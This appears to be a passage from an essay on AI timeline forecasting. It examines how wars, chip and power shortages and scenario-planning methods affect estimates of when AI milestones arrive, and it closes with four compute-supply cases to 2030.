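Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) handled war very differently in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They split the forecast into ten events that all had to happen, estimated the probability of each given the ones before it, and multiplied the probabilities. The result was far below the roughly 10% to 45% chance of AGI by 2043 given by the judges of the contest they entered.

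Five of the events concern technology and industry. Researchers have to invent the algorithms (60%) and a way for AI to learn faster than people (40%). Running costs have to fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker (16%), companies have to build cheap and capable robots (60%), and the production of chips and power has to grow massively (46%). The other five events are avoiding derailment by human regulation (70%), delay caused by AI itself (90%), wars (70%), pandemics (90%) and severe depressions (95%). The product of all ten probabilities is 0.4%.

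War contributes little to that result, which comes mostly from the cost of running AI and the other technical steps. The five technical steps alone multiply to 1.1%, and removing war from the calculation raises the final figure only from 0.4% to 0.6%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave war a 30% chance of derailing AGI over nearly 20 years, or about 1.8% a year, which is less than the illustrative 3% above.

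Multiplying the ten probabilities is valid if each one is conditional on the earlier steps, so the usual objection, that the events are not independent, doesn't by itself invalidate the estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to make their probabilities conditional. For instance, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build fabs and power stations much faster than today's world does. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argue that their steps are general enough to cover the alternative routes.

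Conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. Once researchers have invented the algorithms and made them cheap to run, investors have an enormous incentive to pay for chips and robots, and it is easy to raise the probabilities of those later steps by too little. These errors compound. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had made every step's chance of failure twice as high as it should be, the right answer would be 12%, which is within the judges' range, rather than 0.4%.

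They also apply the same 30% risk from war whether the technical steps succeed in 2028 or 2042, although an earlier success leaves fewer years in which a war could come first. At the yearly rate that 30% implies, the risk over the first five years was about 9%. If AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2030, a war that delays it by five years also doesn't prevent it by 2043. Part of their 30% may already allow for this, as their figure for depressions explicitly does, but they don't separate the chance of a war from the chance that its delay lasts past 2043.

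Their milestone was still more exposed to a conflict over Taiwan than most. It required AI and robots to do most human work, which could take far more chips than training one very capable model. A war that began after that model existed could delay its use across the economy for years.

### How AI could change the chance of war

The yearly chance of conflict discussed so far does not depend on AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected progress towards AGI to raise the odds of war substantially, because a rival might lose its exports, military power and standing if the United States reached AGI first. According to the LessWrong post, rapid AI progress would probably increase the danger, but a war would not necessarily be about AI, since Xi has older reasons to want Taiwan and may act before either government takes AGI seriously.

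If AI does make war more likely, near forecasts are less safe than the table above implies, because fast progress shortens the exposure to war but also makes each remaining year more dangerous. If the yearly chance of a conflict is 3% until two years before the milestone and 10% in the last two years, a conflict comes first 19% of the time for a milestone two years away, about three times as often as with a constant 3% chance. The figures for milestones five and fifteen years away rise to 26% and 45%.

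A strong interest in AI could also deter China from destroying Taiwan's fabs for a while, because China depends on them for much of its own compute. That restraint would weaken as China's own chip production improved. If the two governments recognised the importance of AGI during a war, the post predicts attacks on fabs and data centres in other countries too, including the American plants in Arizona that would otherwise serve as a reserve.

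## What scenario planning does to forecasts

Scenario planning is a systematic way to work out what would follow from events whose likelihood nobody can reliably estimate, such as a blockade of Taiwan or a two-year memory shortage. Planners write a few distinct, internally consistent futures and test a plan against all of them without naming a best guess. According to *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005), rerunning a forecast with oil at $20 or $40 a barrel isn't scenario planning, because a scenario also has to explain how the world got to that price.

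Scenario planning can test a conclusion about AI timelines, such as "AI will outperform human programmers by 2030", the same way it tests a plan. If the conclusion holds in every plausible supply case, forecasters don't need to know how likely each case is. If it fails in some, they know which probabilities are worth estimating.

### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

Scenario planning owes its reputation to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Pierre Wack, who was a planner there for a decade, recalls in *Scenarios* (1985) that from 1965 Shell used a system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. Shell's longer-term studies suggested that oil would become scarce and that the producing countries would gain power over its price. In 1971 the company began to try scenarios alongside the old system.

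The first set of scenarios failed. It had four futures: no surprises, a tripling of the tax that producer governments took, slow economic growth, and a switch to coal and nuclear power. Managers found them reasonable but had no idea how to use them, because the scenarios only put numbers on uncertainties that everyone already knew about.

Wack's team then looked for "predetermined elements", events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet arrived. Heavy rain on the upper Ganges, for example, means high water at Benares several days later. In the oil market, the team found that no producing country had both large reserves and a use for much more money. Saudi Arabia could pump far more oil, but it would earn more than it could usefully spend. So the output growth that oil companies were counting on was unlikely.

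In September 1972 the team showed senior managers two groups of scenarios. In one, producers restricted supply around 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. Wack used the other group, in which oil stayed plentiful, to show how much would have to go right. One of those scenarios needed three miracles: large discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to drain their reserves for money they couldn't spend, and no war or accident in a market without spare capacity. Shell's explorers estimated about a 30% chance of finding enough oil in each region. If the regions were independent, the chance of success in even three of them would be less than 3%.

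The oil embargo came in autumn 1973, about two years earlier than the scenarios had placed it. Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios by then. He concluded that a scenario is useless unless it changes how managers think the world works. He also thought his own six scenarios had been too many, and in the second article he described another futurist's six as "impenetrable".

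Shell (2013) credits the 1973 scenarios with gains of billions of dollars, from refineries and other installations that it sold or chose not to replace. Insiders and historians have since given a more mixed account. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, Jefferson (2022), Shell's former chief economist, points out that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. He had privately suggested $10 to $12 to Shell's chairman, which turned out to be about right. The early scenarios also encouraged Shell to buy half of a nuclear reactor company in 1973. Shell gave up its stake in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably.

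Other companies also anticipated the crisis. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, describes a study from around 1967 in which BP expected OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, to restrict supply. She argues that Shell used its scenarios partly to persuade governments and the public that multinational companies should keep running the world oil market. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, found that other oil companies had also warned governments of shortages. He cites another historian, Bretton Fosbrook, who doubts that the scenarios changed Shell's operations, but Turnbull concluded from Wack's papers that they had some influence.

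Shell's planners were right about the mechanism, but they were off by two years on the date and by a factor of nearly two on the price. That was accurate enough for deciding whether to build another refinery, which would have lost money in almost any version of the crisis. It would be less useful for predicting the date of an AI milestone, which also requires knowing how long the shock will last.

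### What experiments have found

*Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) reports two experiments in which working through scenarios widened people's confidence ranges, the high and low values between which they expect a quantity to fall. Wider ranges are usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow.

Schoemaker, who ran two further experiments on whether people's beliefs are coherent, thinks that scenarios offset overconfidence by exploiting another error. People often judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of its own parts, though it never can be. For example, a blockade that closes Taiwan's fabs in 2028 can't be more probable than a loss of those fabs from any cause by 2030. In his view, the error helps because a detailed story makes a neglected outcome feel likely enough to take seriously.

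The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the correction can go too far. In the exercises he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), political experts considered branching scenarios for countries they knew, such as the possible secession of Quebec from Canada. As they split the possibilities into finer scenarios, they gave each one too much probability, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, made this error most because they could see how almost any scenario might happen.

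A compute forecaster could easily make the same mistake. She might put the chance of a serious supply shock by 2030 at 15%. Asked separately about an earthquake, a blockade, an export ban and a gas shortage, she might say 8%, 12%, 7% and 10%, which combine to about 32% if they are independent. Neither answer is obviously right, because the list may have reminded her of real risks, or each event may have seemed likelier once she pictured it. Splitting a forecast into alternative causes tends to make it too high. The 41% risk calculated earlier from five separate 10% chances has the same weakness, since it depends on the 10% being accurate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders faced the opposite danger, because they multiplied ten steps that all had to succeed, which tends to make a forecast too low.

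Later studies disagree about how scenario planning affects confidence. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran three field experiments with working experts and found no overall rise or fall in their confidence. Experts rated an investment more favourably after seeing a scenario in which it did well, and less favourably after one in which it did badly. Whoever chooses the scenarios can therefore influence experts' judgments. Someone who reads only about a war over Taiwan will probably forecast later dates for AI than someone who reads only about new fabs in Arizona.

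The evidence that scenarios improve people's choices is stronger than the evidence that they improve probability estimates. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. Some used a tool that presented the uncertainty as scenarios, and others used one that presented it as a forecast. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that worked reasonably well across the whole range of possible futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst outcomes. Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning also reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same option is described as a gain or a loss.

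This evidence comes from a handful of studies, mostly of short exercises. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* notes a shortage of research on scenario planning and warns that even well-made scenarios can fail to affect policy. The experiments support using scenarios to find weak points in a conclusion, but not to estimate how likely those weak points are.

### Vivid stories and many cases

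In a 2008 article on projections of energy use and carbon emissions, Granger Morgan and David Keith, who study energy and climate policy, objected to any use of storylines. Their main target was a set of emissions scenarios that climate scientists had published without probabilities. They argued that detail makes a story feel more likely than it is, and that a vivid story makes it harder to think of other routes to the same result, so people underestimate the likelihood of whatever the story leaves out. Any one detailed storyline has almost no chance of coming true exactly. Morgan and Keith wanted analysts to estimate the probability that an outcome falls within a given range, by whatever route.

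Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND keep scenarios but create them last. In their method, robust decision making, analysts run a plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different combinations of assumptions. They mark the runs in which the plan fails, then search for a simple condition that most of the failures share, a step called scenario discovery. The scenario is the set of conditions under which the plan fails. Analysts only have to judge the probability of that set, without a story about how it comes about. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) tested the results of scenario discovery in experiments and interviews with decision makers in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*.

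The earlier example of a chip stock that grows 2.5x a year shows how this works. Suppose a forecaster's dates hold only if the stock is less than nine months behind that trend at the end of 2030. The table varies how long deliveries stop, starting in January 2027; whether suppliers then return to the path they were on or pick up where they left off; and whether underlying growth is 2.5x or 2x a year. Each figure is the number of years the stock is behind the trend at the end of 2030.

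| Deliveries stop for | 2.5x growth, full catch-up | 2.5x growth, no catch-up | 2x growth, full catch-up | 2x growth, no catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 0.04 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 years | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The table has 14 distinct cases, because catch-up makes no difference if deliveries never stop. The forecaster's dates fail in nine of them, including all seven with 2x growth. "Growth slows to 2x" therefore covers seven of the nine failures and gives no false alarms, while "Deliveries stop for a year or more" covers six and gives two false alarms. Slow growth is the better warning, although a storyteller would probably have picked the more dramatic halt in deliveries.

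That result depends on which cases the analyst includes. Four years of growth at 2.2x would leave the stock less than seven months behind, so slow growth alone would no longer make the forecast fail. The share of cases that fail is also not a probability, because nobody has said that the cases are equally likely. A search finds only the dangers that the model can represent. Dean's chip forecast has no term for capacity that suppliers lose, so no number of runs would reveal the risk of a closed fab.

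### Supply shocks in recent AI scenarios

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, comes closer to including a supply shock than any other AI scenario exercise published in 2025 or 2026. In "Open Frontier", one of its five futures, geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and limits compute after 2028. Export controls and conflict in East Asia still restrict supply in 2030.

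But this scenario doesn't show how the conflict would affect AI progress. The office gives Open Frontier and "Slow Burn" the same capability score, 1 out of 5, and describes AI's abilities in nearly the same words. In Slow Burn, progress slows because of compute limits, scarce data and the weaknesses of current AI designs. Open Frontier also combines the shortage with other developments, including strong open-weight models, falling valuations for the leading developers and Chinese dominance outside the United States and Europe. A shortage could instead strengthen the richest American companies, which could outbid everyone else for the remaining chips.

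The office does not estimate likelihoods. For its original set of scenarios, it combined the two extremes of each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations, and removed those that seemed inconsistent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. That is a sensible way to choose test cases, but the votes don't measure how likely each future is.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describes four futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and assigns them no probabilities. The paper mentions supply mainly as a possible cause of the slowdown, in a list of unforeseen bottlenecks that includes energy, infrastructure and investment. It adds eight variants, such as AI with a poor memory or AI limited to digital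 work, but none involves a war, an embargo or the loss of a factory.

The OECD range was probably too low for software, though it was meant to cover the plausible futures. Hobbs and colleagues estimated that by mid-2030 AI would succeed half the time on software tasks of about 4 hours if progress stalled, and of about 2 days if it slowed. By November 2026, METR's measure had reached about a work week, so AI had passed the first figure, and probably the second, within nine months of publication. As with EIA's energy scenarios, the lowest and highest of a few cases make a poor prediction interval.

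Other exercises leave supply shocks out or fold them into a steady trend. In the "Plateau" scenario of the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, AI stagnates because of technical limits, a shortage of data and stalled American investment. For AI 2027, Dean projected a single path for chip production. Europe 2031 has two compute cases, but the world total is the same in both. They differ only in who owns the chips, with Europe's share in 2031 at about 5% in the default case and 15% in the other.

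### Four supply cases to 2030

The four cases below fill that gap. Each changes only the supply of compute, to isolate its effect. The delays come from the earlier examples and apply to the world's stock of chips. A milestone would be delayed less if software kept improving or if the leading developers took chips from other users.

| Case | Assumption | World stock behind trend at the end of 2030 |
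|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | The stock grows 2.5x a year | No delay |
| Slow tightening | Memory and power hold growth to 2x a year from 2027 | About a year |
| Sharp shock, quick recovery | No new chips in 2028, then back on the trend line | About six weeks |
| Long loss of leading-edge fabs | Taiwan's fabs stop in spring 2029 | 1.3 to 1.7 years and growing |

Chip supply also has predetermined elements. Because new fabs take so long to build, nearly all the leading-edge capacity that will operate in 2030 is already running or under construction. Forecasters can count it, along with the lithography machines on order. This capacity sets an upper limit on chip supply in all four cases, but supply could still fall below that limit, because a war can remove capacity far faster than anyone can add it.

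**The trend continues.** The first indicator will be Nvidia's sales once its new Rubin chips reach customers in volume. If growth in computing power sold then returns to 2.5x a year or more, the slight slowdown since 2024 was probably a gap between products. In this scenario, supply gives no reason to revise any of the published dates, though forecasters could still be wrong about how much capability the compute produces.

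**Memory and power tighten slowly.** One sign of a prolonged memory shortage would be prices still rising in mid-2028, when TrendForce expects them to be falling. For power, the sign would be more suppliers reporting, as Broadcom did in September 2026, that they could ship more chips if customers had sites ready. A forecast of an Automated Coder in 2028 would hold up well, because the world's compute stock would be about four months behind trend by the middle of that year, and the leading companies could make up the difference by taking a larger share.

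Dates around 2030 are more exposed, and could slip by up to a year if better methods also depend on compute. The conclusion that the leading developers can keep growing 4x a year to the end of the decade is most clearly at risk, because they would run out of other users' chips to take after about two years. This case is also easy to miss, because no single quarter's figures would look alarming and a forecaster could explain each one away.

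**A sharp shock ends quickly.** An earthquake gives no useful warning, so the best early signal is a lack of slack, such as only a few days' stock of memory or packaging lines with no spare capacity. After a shock, forecasters should check whether the equipment survived and whether products can leave. Estimates of when a plant can restart are less informative, as was the case for QatarEnergy's gas units in 2026.

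In this case, a date two or more years after the halt barely moves. A milestone due during the halt is more exposed, because the stock is a full year behind when deliveries resume. Near dates are therefore more vulnerable to a shock that occurs before them, although there is less time for one to occur. If suppliers can't catch up, the six-week delay becomes a full year, and the planner has to move the case to a different row of the table.

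**The leading-edge fabs stay closed.** The most direct warning of this scenario would be Chinese coast guard ships boarding merchant vessels bound for Taiwan, as in the opening of the CSIS war game. Another win for the ruling party in Taiwan's 2028 election could be an earlier warning. At the illustrative 3% a year used earlier, the chance of a long closure starting by the end of 2030 is about 11%.

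The timing of the loss would matter more here than in any other case. In the AI Futures Project's model, for example, freezing compute in 2027 caused a far longer delay than freezing it in 2029. Forecasts for the next year or two would mostly hold, since developers could keep using the chips they have and buy or rent others, but forecasts for the early 2030s would not. Any claim that shocks only cause delays of a few months would also fail.
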